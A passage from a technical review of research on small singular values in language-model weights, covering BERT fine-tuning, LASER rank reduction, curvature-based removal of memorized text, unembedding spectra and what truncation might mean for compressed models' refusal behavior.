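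The comparison does not establish this, because the two conditions differ in more than one way. Cutting the tail after fine-tuning removes whatever fine-tuning put there, but it also leaves the model no chance to adapt, whereas a model cut before fine-tuning can repair the damage during training.

Fine-tuning can recover most of the performance lost to truncation. When Hsu and colleagues kept only the top 33 percent of the ranks in BERT's transformer layers, the average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, fell from 84.1 to 42.9. A second round of fine-tuning brought it back to 80.1. This repair sometimes fails. ALBERT-large, a compact relative of BERT, fell from 91.7 to 54.2 percent on one task after truncation and ended at 49.5 percent after more training. But if fine-tuning can usually make up for the loss of two thirds of the ranks, it could make up for the loss of the smallest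 tenth even if pretrained BERT relied on that tenth heavily.

The order of fine-tuning and deleting the tail can matter even if fine-tuning doesn't change the tail weights. Suppose a pretrained model already has two signals that indicate a "yes" answer. A tail direction contributes 2 when the answer is yes, a top direction contributes 1, and both contribute 0 when it is no. Fine-tuning only has to set a threshold on their sum, and it sets a threshold of 1.5. If someone then deletes the tail direction, the sum never exceeds 1 and the model always answers "no". If the deletion comes first, fine-tuning sets the threshold at 0.5 and every answer is correct.

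The Pythia results also count against the claim that small singular values matter only after fine-tuning, because Pythia had not been fine-tuned and the smallest values in its feed-forward matrices still mattered. The equivalent test in BERT would remove the smallest tenth from the pretrained model and, without further training, measure how well it fills in missing words, the task it was pretrained on. BoolQ accuracy would not work for this test, because BERT has to be trained on BoolQ before it can answer the questions.

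A cleaner test of whether fine-tuning stores something essential in the tail would remove only what fine-tuning added there. Let W be the fine-tuned matrix, ΔW the change made by fine-tuning, and P and Q the projections onto the tail output and tail input directions of W. Ordinary deletion subtracts PWQ, which contains pretrained weights as well as the update. The cleaner test would subtract only PΔWQ. If accuracy still collapsed, fine-tuning would have stored something essential in the tail. If accuracy collapsed only under ordinary deletion, the model would depend on pretrained structure there.

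In a related experiment in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on two tasks about the relationship between texts, then replaced its singular vectors with those of the pretrained model while keeping the fine-tuned singular values. Performance hardly changed, but it fell substantially when they used random vectors or zeros instead. The fine-tuned model evidently depended on these directions, but the pretrained versions were good enough, which shows that a model can depend on directions without storing the fine-tuned behavior in them. The paper concentrates on leading directions, so it doesn't settle whether the tail stores behavior or is only needed for it.

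Yu and colleagues disagree with the earlier results about the tail. They report that trailing directions contribute little to performance, and that masking directions from the tail upwards barely changes it. Hsu and colleagues used the same size of BERT, and their eight tasks included both of the tasks just mentioned. One possible reason for the disagreement is the length of training. An undated project page, *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, describes removing singular values from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The smallest ones were critical early in fine-tuning and became less important as training continued. The ones that mattered were mainly in the early feed-forward layers, as Staats and colleagues found in Pythia. This evidence is weak, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

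Yu and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning does not have to use the tail. They froze all the singular vectors of DeBERTa-V3, another relative of BERT, and trained only a small block of coefficients that reweights and mixes the top directions. Training 0.2 percent of the parameters this way worked about as well as other parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. The resulting ΔW lies entirely within the top directions of the pretrained weights, so any accuracy the model lost when its tail was deleted would have to come from dependence on pretrained structure.

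### From question answering to alignment

The paper's warning about alignment changed between versions. The first abstract said that removing small singular values from an aligned model may compromise its alignment, and the conclusion of the February 2025 revision said that pruning risks eliminating alignment. The final version's abstract does not mention alignment and presents the findings as guidance for pruning and compression.

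Later papers sometimes state the claim more strongly than the experiments support. *SMoA* (2026) credits Staats and colleagues with showing that removing small singular values can raise perplexity "especially after alignment", but the perplexity tests used a pretrained model. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) likewise describes small singular values as important especially after fine-tuning or alignment. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) credits Staats and colleagues with demonstrating that fine-tuning primarily affects directions with small singular values, but the BERT experiment compared accuracies after deletion, which cannot show where the weights changed.

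Applying the BoolQ result to refusal requires assuming that safety training changes a large chat model in the way that question answering changed BERT, and that truncation would damage alignment in particular. Both assumptions are uncertain. Only BoolQ accuracy was measured after the deletions in BERT, so the experiment cannot show whether the fine-tuned skill suffered more than the model's general language ability. Version (c) of the hypothesis depends on that difference. Version (a), which places the behavior mostly in the tail, has little support even for the tasks tested, since removing the largest tenth did far more harm, about five times as much in Hsu and colleagues' figures.

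Removing the smallest tenth of the directions is useful as a diagnosis, but it removes too little to save memory. Practical truncation removes much more, including middle directions. Those directions mattered relatively little in these experiments when removed one tenth at a time, but the damage from removing several tenths together may not equal the sum of the separate losses.

If safety training behaves like BoolQ training, a developer could truncate the model before safety training as a precaution, or repeat the safety training after truncation. Many compression pipelines include a round of retraining, but retraining on general text rewards the model for predicting that text, whether or not it still refuses harmful requests. General ability could then recover while refusal did not, and the compressed model would fit version (c) even if truncation had initially damaged both equally.

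## Rare facts and memorized text

The experiments on BERT and Pythia measured averages, so they could not show whether the tail specializes in rare material. Researchers can test this with facts by counting how often each one appears in a public training set, then removing the tail and checking whether the model still gets it right.

### Why rare facts might end up in the tail

Suppose a weight matrix works as a memory that links input vectors ("the United Nations headquarters is located in") to output vectors ("New York City"). If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, each fact is one rank-one piece of the matrix. Gradient descent reduces the average error over the training data, so a fact's piece initially grows in proportion to how often the fact appears. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a case in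 which a fifth of the facts make up four fifths of the training data. Each common fact is then 16 times as frequent as each rare one, and after one step its singular value is about 16 times as large. Removing the smallest singular values at that point would delete the rare facts first.

This link between frequency and singular value can weaken as training continues. In the simulations, the gap between the best-learned and worst-learned facts first widened, then closed as the model learned all of them. The link also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Muon makes all the singular values of an update equal, so the model learns rare and common facts at almost the same rate. With Adam, the usual choice, the outcome depended on how the vectors for different facts overlapped.

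Wang and colleagues also trained small language models on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Models trained with either optimizer did well on the people who appeared often, but those trained with Muon did much better on the rare ones. In separate runs on web text, Muon spread spectral energy more evenly. The theory therefore predicts that the tail of the spectrum contains weakly learned facts, and how much these overlap with the rare facts depends on training.

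### LASER: better recall from a truncated matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, reported a result that seems to contradict this prediction. They removed most of the small singular values from a single matrix, and the model got better at recalling facts, especially rare ones. (This is among the gains that Staats and colleagues tried to reconcile with the damage in BERT.)

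Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), searches over edits that each specify a type of matrix, a layer and the fraction of the rank to keep. In most tests, they tried both feed-forward matrices in every layer, at seven fractions from 90 percent down to 1 percent. They chose the edit with the best accuracy on a fifth of the questions and then, without training the model further, measured its accuracy on the rest.

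The main test used GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, and CounterFact, a set of questions about simple facts, such as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The best single-layer edit kept 1 percent of the rank of the up-projection in the last block, or about 40 of its 4,096 directions. This raised accuracy from 13.1 to 24.0 percent, and truncating several layers raised it to 29.2 percent. Edits to the up-projections worsened perplexity on the Pile, GPT-J's training text, from 4.8 to 5.0.

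Truncating early feed-forward matrices made the model worse, and gains began around layer 20. Attention matrices tolerated heavy truncation but gained little from it. Results also varied by task and model. GPT-J became much better at identifying a person's gender from a short biography (from 70.9 to 97.5 percent), but it did not improve on HotpotQA, a set of harder questions with longer answers. Llama 2 improved only from 35.6 to 37.6 percent on CounterFact.

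Sharma and colleagues measured how common each fact was by counting the texts in the Pile that mentioned both its subject and its answer. The facts that GPT-J got right only after truncation were mostly rare, and the gain was largest for those with fewer than 50 mentions. However, their chart shows the ratio of corrected answers to answers that were already correct. If GPT-J answered few questions about rare facts correctly before truncation, this ratio would exaggerate the gain on those facts.

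### What the removed directions contained

Sharma and colleagues also reversed the edit, keeping only the small singular values, and tested questions the model answered correctly only after LASER. With this reversed edit, the model gave either a very common word or a wrong answer of the right type. Asked for the original language of the film *Hussar Ballad*, it answered "Russian" with only the large singular values and "Portuguese" with only the small ones. For the native language of Isaac Massa, the answers were "Dutch" and "the", respectively. The unedited model usually gave a common word on these questions. Sharma and colleagues hypothesize that the two parts of the matrix produce conflicting answers, which combine into a generic one.

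On this evidence, the tail of the truncated matrix interfered with the recall of rare facts rather than storing them. The matrix may not have stored the facts at all. Earlier layers may already have retrieved the answer before the last block pushed the output towards common words. Two further tests by Sharma and colleagues fit this reading. Removing the layer completely could also work better than leaving it intact, though truncation worked better still. Setting the individual weights with the smallest absolute values to zero, without any SVD, gave a similar improvement, so the gain from truncation is weak evidence that small singular values have a special role.

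*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) offers a more detailed explanation. Feed-forward layers quickly learn which words tend to follow which, such as "the" after "in", and these associations compete with answers that depend on the rest of the sentence. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B assigned a probability of 50 percent to "the" and 8 percent to "Spain". After LASER, it assigned 3 percent to "the" and 30 percent to "Spain".

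Chen and colleagues also prove that, in a model consisting of a single matrix, such a habit can occupy the weakest direction. For example, suppose two inputs each have their own correct answer, but a generic token replaces the answer in 27 percent of training examples. The trained matrix might give the first input a score of 4 for its own answer, −7 for the other input's answer and 3 for the generic token, with the two answers' scores swapped for the second input. Its singular values are 11 and about 5.2. The stronger direction separates the two inputs, and the weaker one raises the generic token's score for both. Deleting the weaker direction changes the first input's scores to 5.5, −5.5 and 0, and the probability of the generic token drops from 27 to 0.4 percent for both inputs. The deleted association applied to more than a quarter of the training examples, so it was not rare.

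### Whether the gains hold up

Results on newer models are mixed. Chen and colleagues tested LASER on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. It raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent with one worked example in the prompt, but lowered it from 82.7 to 82.3 percent with the standard eight. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points with one example and lost 2.2 points with eight. A clearer prompt can also have the same effect as truncation. For example, the unedited Pythia-1B predicts "Spain" after "Madrid is located in the country of".

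In *Compress to Impress*, a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) found that 100 examples are enough to choose a good edit. They infer that the edit mostly adapts the model to the format of the questions. They tested only GPT-J and the older, smaller RoBERTa, so the gains may not extend to current models. The gains also depended heavily on the search method. On a reasoning task, the original selection procedure raised GPT-J's accuracy from 37.1 to only 38.3 percent, while choosing the edit on 100 random questions raised it to 62.6 percent. There is also no settled rule about where to cut. *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts LASER to tensors, keeps more of the rank in the late layers, where the original paper found its largest gains.

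Cutting one well-chosen matrix is also very different from compressing a whole model. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) reports a test in which low-rank compression at a uniform rate removed 10 percent of Llama-2-7B's parameters. Accuracy fell from 26.0 to 3.4 percent on NQOpen, a set of factual questions that the model answers from memory, and from 78.1 to 67.7 percent on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense. Guessing would score 50 percent on PIQA, so the model kept about 63 percent of its margin over chance there, but only 13 percent of its NQOpen score. When the method chose a suitable rank for each matrix, the model scored 22.1 percent on NQOpen and 78.1 percent on PIQA.

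Compressing the whole model thus damaged factual recall more than common sense. The NQOpen scores do not distinguish rare facts from common ones, so they cannot show which are more fragile. The comparison by Wu and colleagues mostly suggested that common facts are.

### Ranking weights by loss curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized content by ranking directions in weight space according to loss curvature instead of singular value. The loss is the model's average prediction error, and its curvature along a direction measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move that way. Near a minimum, a step of size s raises the loss by about ½ × curvature × s².

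For a single memorized passage, the curvature is high in some directions, because a small change to the weights along those directions stops the model from reciting the passage. Different passages depend on different directions, so the curvature in these directions is low when averaged over many texts. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1, ten times as high. The directions that matter for memorized content should therefore rank low by average curvature.

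Computing the curvature of a large model exactly is infeasible, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix W, they collected the activations that enter it and the gradients of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens. The main directions of the activations are v₁, v₂, … with average squared sizes μ₁, μ₂, …, and those of the gradients are u₁, u₂, … with average squared sizes λ₁, λ₂, …. The matrix then splits into components, one for each pair of directions:

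W = sum over all i and j of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

A component ranks high if activations are typically large along its input direction and the loss is sensitive to its output direction. The size of its weight, Cᵢⱼ, does not affect the ranking, whereas plain truncation ranks by gain alone. The edit keeps just enough of the highest-ranked components to account for a chosen share of the total curvature and sets the rest to zero.

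### What the curvature edit removed

The main test used OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. Merullo and colleagues edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60 percent of the curvature. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorized and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. The edit reduced the rate of exact matches from 99.9 to 3.4 percent and raised perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8.

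Removing the smallest singular values instead worked about as well, reducing exact recitation to 3.0 percent at a perplexity of 22.5. Memorized text may therefore depend on the singular tail too, but exact recitation is a fragile measure, since a model that gets each token right 93 percent of the time recites 48 in a row only about 3 percent of the time. On a second set, of famous quotations, which required only eight correct tokens, the success rate was 16.1 percent after the curvature edit and 17.5 percent after the singular-value edit. Those rates still imply an error on about one token in five. The paper does not compare either edit with removing random directions, so its results cannot separate the effect of removing the tail from that of general damage. In the last layer, memorized text activated the top tenth of the singular directions 26 percent more strongly than other text did,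 which is some evidence against dependence on the tail.

Merullo and colleagues ran a more controlled test on an image classifier. They gave a tenth of its training images random labels, which it could learn only by memorizing them one by one. When they kept only the strongest 5 percent of singular directions in selected layers, the share of mislabeled images for which the classifier gave the random label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 percent, and the share for which it gave the true class rose from 10.5 to 58.9 percent. Its accuracy on new images rose slightly, from 67.0 to 67.8 percent. The curvature edit suppressed the random labels equally well and raised accuracy on new images to 71.7 percent. The memorized labels evidently depended on directions outside the strongest 5 percent, but removing all the others at once cannot show whether those directions were in the weakest tenth.

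In the language model, the effect of the curvature edit depended strongly on the kind of task:

| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

After the edit, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 78.0 to 64.8 percent. When the prompt included the relevant article, it fell only from 76.0 to 72.0 percent, so the edit mainly hurt recall of facts from the weights. The damage to arithmetic was similarly specific. In a problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model reproduced every step of the original solution, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 percent.

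General damage does not explain this pattern. Merullo and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a list of memorized passages to learn which individual weights to delete. It left the model with a slightly worse perplexity than the curvature edit did, 23.6, but a higher GSM8K score, 61.0 percent compared with 44.7 percent. The unedited model scored 67.5 percent. The low-curvature components therefore mattered for arithmetic in particular. The paper leaves open whether they hold memorized sums or a precise procedure used for few inputs.

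The paper also reports that accuracy on frequent types of fact, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on a rarer type, the chief executives of companies, fell by 78 percent. This comparison is rough because the ranking of facts by frequency was approximate and came from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

### Two meanings of "rare"

The LASER study measures rarity by counting how often the training data mentions a fact. By that measure, its results are evidence against a simple link between rarity and the tail of the spectrum. The model retained rare facts after nearly all the directions in a matrix were removed, and the removed part pushed the model toward some of the most common words in English.

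In the curvature study, a direction is rare if few inputs depend on it, but the memorized passages themselves may have been common in the training data. They included website boilerplate, Bible verses and famous quotations, which probably recur many times in almost the same words. Curvature is also a poor guide to individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured curvature with respect to the inputs of image generators. It found that curvature could signal when a model had begun to memorize but could not show how often the model copied a particular image.

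The two studies are compatible because a direction's gain doesn't determine how often it is used. Truncation would keep a direction with a gain of 5 that only one token in a million uses, but a curvature edit would probably remove it. A direction with a gain of 0.3 that nearly every sentence uses would be lost to truncation but would probably survive a curvature edit. Rare facts may resemble the first direction, and the habit of answering "the" may resemble the second.

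This distinction matters for refusal, which Merullo and colleagues did not test. If some directions are active only on harmful requests, they will rank low in curvature when the sample text contains none, even if their singular values are large. A compression method that uses sample text to decide what to keep could then delete directions with large singular values that plain truncation would keep.

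## The smallest directions of the output layer

Most weight matrices in a language model have many layers after them that can amplify or correct an error, which makes it hard to trace what a weak direction contributes. The last matrix, the unembedding, has no layers after it. It turns the final activation into one score per token, called a logit, and the softmax, a fixed formula, converts the logits into probabilities. Weilun Xu used this short path to measure how much each part of the unembedding's spectrum matters for the next token.

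Every token has its own row in the unembedding, so each output direction is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the tokens that score highest in the top 30 patterns of three models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-scoring tokens in the strongest pattern are punctuation and words such as "the" and "to", while in some of the weaker ones they are category nouns or programming terms.

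### Logit distance and prediction change

Suppose a change to the final activation adds δₜ to the logit of token t. Adding the same amount to every logit would not affect the probabilities, so Xu first subtracts the average of the δₜ. The logit distance D then measures how far the logits move, and the prediction change K measures how far the probabilities move from their old values p to their new values p′:

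D = sum over t of δₜ²

K = sum over t of pₜ ln(pₜ/p′ₜ)

For small changes, K is close to a simpler quantity, the Fisher term F. This is half the variance of the δₜ when each token counts in proportion to its probability:

F = ½ Varₚ(δ) = ½ × sum over t of pₜ(δₜ − δ̄)², where δ̄ = sum over t of pₜδₜ

In the example about pouring milk, suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50 percent each. Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives a logit distance of D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. With ε = 0.2, D is 0.08, F is 0.02, and the split becomes about 60 to 40, which noticeably affects what the model writes. If the two tokens instead have a probability of one in a million each, D is still 0.08, but F is only 0.00000004 and the change has no noticeable effect.

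The same quantities are easy to compute for a single singular direction. A change of length ε along the input direction vᵢ changes the logits by εσᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the matching output direction, a unit vector with one entry per token. Therefore:

D = ε²σᵢ²

F = ½ε²σᵢ² Varₚ(aᵢ)

F/D = ½ Varₚ(aᵢ)

The singular value cancels, so the prediction change per unit of logit distance depends only on how much the likely tokens differ within the pattern aᵢ. Pythia-1B's unembedding has 50,304 rows, so a typical entry of aᵢ is about 0.0045 in size. At any singular value, "cup" and "glass" could have entries of 0.0045 and −0.0045, which makes F/D about 0.00001, or entries of 0.05 and −0.05, which makes it about 125 times as large.

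The singular value cancels in the ratio, but F itself still contains σᵢ², so a direction with half the singular value needs four times the variance to have the same effect. The algebra therefore doesn't determine whether the weakest directions matter in a real model.

### Replacing one band at a time

Xu divided the unembedding's singular directions into twenty equal bands, from the largest singular values to the smallest. The experiment used ten base models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and two Qwen3 models. Each model predicted the next token in 1,536 web documents, cut to 128 tokens each.

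Xu computed an average activation from 512 of the documents. In each of the other 1,024, Xu replaced the part of the final activation within one band with the same part of the average. This removes what was specific to the document in those directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. As a control, Xu made the same replacement in eight random subspaces with as many directions as the band, then rescaled each random change to the length of the band's change.

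Changes in the bottom band moved the logits less than the random changes did, as the band's small singular values imply. On average, however, the bottom-band changes altered the prediction several times as much in every model, and increased the loss (the negative log probability of the actual next token) several times as much. They replaced the model's most likely token in 25 to 48 percent of documents, compared with 10 to 29 percent for the random changes.

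The effect is concentrated at the very end of the spectrum. Over most of the twenty bands, F/D stayed within about a factor of two of its value for random changes. It rose steeply over the last few bands and peaked in the bottom one in all ten models. The largest singular value in the bottom band is within 0.3 percent of the next one up, so a plot of the singular values would not show where the effect begins.

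The results varied widely between documents. Per unit of logit distance, the bottom band changed predictions more than the random changes did in 83 to 93 percent of documents. Its total effect on predictions was larger in only 47 to 68 percent, because it moved the logits much less. The median document had almost no extra loss. The tenth of documents with the most extra loss accounted for 63 to 115 percent of the total (a share above 100 percent means that loss fell on balance across the other documents).

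In nine of the ten models, replacing the top band's component raised the loss at least as much as replacing the bottom band's. Across those nine, the increase was 0.96 to 1.75 nats (natural-log units) for the top band and 0.17 to 1.23 nats for the bottom band. Each additional nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7. Ranking the bands by singular value therefore correctly puts the top band first but wrongly puts the bottom band last.

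### How likely tokens differ

Xu's explanation is that the model's leading candidates for the next token differ from each other along the weakest directions. Let w₁ and w₂ be the unembedding rows of the two most likely tokens. A change to the activation shifts the odds between these tokens according to its dot product with w₁ − w₂. The bottom band contains 5 percent of the directions, so it would hold 5 percent of a random vector's squared length on average. It holds several times that share of the squared length of w₁ − w₂, but less than 5 percent when the two tokens are drawn at random from the vocabulary.

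Most of this is due to how common the tokens are. When Xu drew pairs in proportion to the probability the models usually gave each token, the bottom band's share was 7 to 11 times its share for uniformly random pairs. It rose by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.6 for the two leading candidates in an actual context. A singular value depends on the whole vocabulary, most of which is rarely used, so common tokens can differ considerably along a direction without giving it a large singular value. The tail of the output layer therefore helps the model choose between common words, which is nearly the opposite of storing rare material.

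Several further results support the explanation. The extra loss appeared only in documents where the bottom band held more than 5 percent of w₁ − w₂. It also depended on the model's confidence. In the Pythia models, it was 0.23 to 2.02 nats in the third of documents where the model was most certain and 0.01 to 0.33 nats in the third where it was least certain. Xu removed the effect by raising the softmax temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens. The bottom band changed the prediction 3.6 to 10.4 times as much as random changes did at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.09 to 0.30 times as much at a temperature of 8.

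Xu also transplanted the bottom-band component between documents, using donors whose most likely next token was the recipient's second most likely. The donor's token then became the recipient's top prediction in 48 to 66 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 40 percent for random transplants of the same length. The band evidently helps determine which of the two tokens ranks first.

Training may produce this arrangement. In simplified models, the weights that rule out implausible tokens keep growing, while the weights that set the odds among plausible ones stop growing at a finite size. Xu suggests that the weights that stop growing might end up at the bottom of the spectrum, but has not tested this by tracking a model through training.

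### The cost of truncating by singular value

Removing a direction's component and keeping its average is the same as truncating the unembedding and adding a constant to the logits. Xu's experiment is therefore also a test of compression. The average effect of removing direction i on the prediction is approximately

average of ½ × σᵢ² × (deviation of the activation along vᵢ)² × Varₚ(aᵢ)

Plain truncation uses only the first factor, σᵢ². The other two were both large at the bottom of the spectrum. In the eight largest models in the study, replacing the bottom band's component changed the activation 2.8 to 5.6 times as much, in squared length, as the same replacement in a random subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, this larger change more than made up for the low gain, so removing the bottom band changed even the logits more than removing a random subspace did.

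At 20 percent of the rank, truncation by singular value raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than removing the same number of random directions. Perplexity was therefore 12 to roughly 250 percent higher than with random removal. No other truncation of the same rank changes the weights less (the Eckart–Young theorem), but that did not help the predictions.

When Xu ranked the same singular directions by all three factors, truncation raised the loss less than random removal did, by 0.07 to 0.28 nats. This ranking needs only one pass over the 512 calibration documents. The directions removed under the two rankings overlapped by at most 27 percent.

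Activation-aware truncation, which uses the first two factors and can remove any subspace, did better still in most models. At 20 percent of the rank, about half of what it removed lay in the four bottom bands, so those bands contain a good deal that can be removed with little harm. Most of the damage from plain truncation therefore seems to come from ignoring the activations, as it did in the BERT experiments with weighted SVD. Xu did not retrain any of the truncated models, and retraining may repair some of the damage.

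### Attention sinks and confidence

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, had already found that the same directions serve a purpose inside the network. Working with the LLaMA-2 models, Cancedda defined a "dark" subspace as the 5 percent of the unembedding's input directions with the smallest singular values. The name is an analogy with dark matter, because activations in this subspace have little direct effect on the logits. Cancedda removed parts of the spectrum from the activations after a given layer, then measured the loss on 405 English prompts.

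When Cancedda removed directions after an early layer, the loss stayed high until the last 5 percent of directions were restored. This happens because each attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the preceding tokens, even when none are relevant. The model therefore learns to send the surplus to an "attention sink", the special token that begins every prompt, where it has no effect. In LLaMA-2 13B, the feed-forward part of the fourth block marks the sink by adding a very large vector to the first token's activation, and this vector lies almost entirely in the dark subspace.

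A swap experiment confirmed this role. Cancedda exchanged the dark component of each activation with the one at the same position in another prompt, instead of deleting it. The first token's activation is the same in every prompt, so the swap left the sink intact while disturbing all the other tokens. The sharp improvement from restoring the last 5 percent disappeared, and it returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token. With the sink preserved, removing a quarter of the directions after layer 12, all from just above the bottom band, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74 nats.

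Attention sinks cannot explain Xu's results, because Xu changed the activation after the last attention layer. Xu also notes that in Cancedda's data, removing the dark subspace after the final layers raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same rank. Truncating the unembedding would not destroy the sinks in LLaMA-2, because the attention heads do not use that matrix. The vector that marks the sink lies in the tail of the unembedding, but it is so large that it probably comes from a strong direction of the feed-forward matrix that produces it.

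*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes another use of these directions. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the activation by its size. Certain neurons in the last layer write mostly into the bottom singular directions. Their output makes the activation larger, so the division shrinks everything else in it, which makes the model less confident without favoring any token. Xu blocked this effect by holding the divisor fixed. When Xu let the divisor vary as it normally does, the bottom band's effect on the prediction, measured relative to that of random changes, was the same or up to 21 percent larger.

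### A hallucination detector that uses the bottom band

Researchers disagree about whether the band matters for prediction. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *HARP* that the last 5 percent of the unembedding's singular values can be "safely ignored". They removed the corresponding part of the final activation and report that the tokens the model had chosen kept their top rankings. Xu repeated the removal in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models they used. On web text, the most likely token stayed in first place in 47 percent of documents, compared with 68 percent after random removals of the same length. The results may differ because the HARP experiments used questions with short answers. Xu also cites work by Joshi and colleagues in which removing the smallest 5 to 15 percent of singular values barely changed task accuracy. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss a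 substantial change in a model's predictions.

Hu and colleagues wanted to isolate these directions because they believe the directions contain traces of the model's reasoning. They trained a small classifier to detect false answers from the bottom-band component of the activation. They measured its AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random false answer a higher falsehood score than a random correct one. Random guessing would give 50 percent. On two datasets and two models, the AUROC was 84 to 89 percent with the bottom directions and 60 to 76 percent with randomly chosen singular directions.

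This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a safety-relevant property. It shows that the activations in the band carry information about whether an answer is true, but not that the model uses this information. The comparison with random directions is also uneven, because the band holds far more of the activation than its number of directions suggests. Xu found that the bottom 5 percent of directions contain 24 percent of the final activation's squared length in Llama-3.1-8B and 69 percent in Qwen3-8B. A classifier would therefore probably find more of almost any signal in the band than in random directions.

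### Concept directions in the tail

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) report in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* that concept directions in activation space lie toward the "spectral tail". The spectrum is that of the unembedding, not the activations. The paper averages γγᵀ over the tokens of one language, where γ is a token's row in the unembedding, and sorts the average's eigenvectors by eigenvalue. Apart from a small added constant, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values of the unembedding restricted to that language's tokens. The paper's "high-variance" directions are those along which token rows have large components.

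The study covered 17 models and 27 simple concepts, such as male versus female or country versus capital. For each concept, Acharya and colleagues averaged the difference between the final-layer activations of paired words. They then added up singular directions, starting with the largest, until these accounted for half of the averaged vector's squared length. On average, the directions included held 93 percent of the spectral energy, compared with 76 percent for a random vector, so the concept vectors lay further toward the tail.

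Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and OLMoE are exceptions to this pattern. Their concept directions lay only as far into the tail as random vectors, or less far. Subtracting the activations of paired words may also create part of the effect, because it cancels whatever the two words share, and much of that may lie along the top directions. Acharya and colleagues tried to rule this out with methods that involve no subtraction, but the results are less convincing when compared with random vectors. For Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier trained to recognize the concepts scored −0.185 on their measure of lean toward the tail, compared with −0.175 for random vectors, where more negative means further into the tail.

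The average difference between the token rows of paired words showed the opposite tendency, leaning toward the top of the spectrum in all four models tested. Differences between random tokens leaned slightly toward the tail. The two studies compared different things, so this does not necessarily contradict Xu's result that the bottom band holds several times its proportional share of the difference between the leading candidates' rows. Xu used pairs of tokens that compete in one context, such as "cup" and "glass", while Acharya and colleagues averaged over many pairs with the same relationship, which keeps what the pairs have in common and cancels the rest. Xu also subtracted the average token row before computing the spectrum, and Acharya and colleagues did not.

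Acharya and colleagues also added parts of the concept directions to the activations at four intermediate layers. In Gemma-2-2B, at one of the strengths they tried, adding the part along the top tenth of the spectrum raised perplexity by 4.8 percent, while adding the part along the bottom tenth raised it by 1.8 percent. The top part also raised perplexity more than the bottom part in two Llama models, but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. They say it is an open question whether any of this extends to abstract concepts such as honesty.

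### From common words to refusals

None of these studies measured refusal. Xu included two instruction-tuned models, and F/D again peaked in their bottom bands, but Xu tested them on ordinary web text without chat formatting. The results are strong evidence that, for this one matrix and on everyday text and code, a direction with a small singular value can still be important. They do not suggest that rare behaviors are lost first, since truncation damaged ordinary predictions enough to raise perplexity.

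Safety training may not change the unembedding much. When Miyashita compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, the top 30 output patterns were virtually identical. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several patterns changed, but those containing offensive vocabulary persisted. Miyashita proposes this kind of inspection as a safety audit, but it covers at most the top 2 percent of directions, and finding a word in a pattern does not show when the model would use it.

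The unembedding could affect refusal even if safety training never changed it, because the model's first word still depends on it. A direct test would compare the unembedding rows of tokens that typically open a refusal and an answer, such as "Sorry" and "Sure", and compute how much of their difference lies in the bottom band. The experimenter would then truncate that band and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests, with random truncation at the same perplexity as a control.

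## Where fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. Developers then add most safety behavior, including refusal, in post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example replies, and often continues with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own replies and training reinforces those that score well. If post-training mostly changed the weak directions of the pretrained weights, truncation would put safety behavior at more risk than abilities learned in pretraining. Four studies compared weights before and after such training, and they seem to disagree about which directions change.

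### Changes in the singular values

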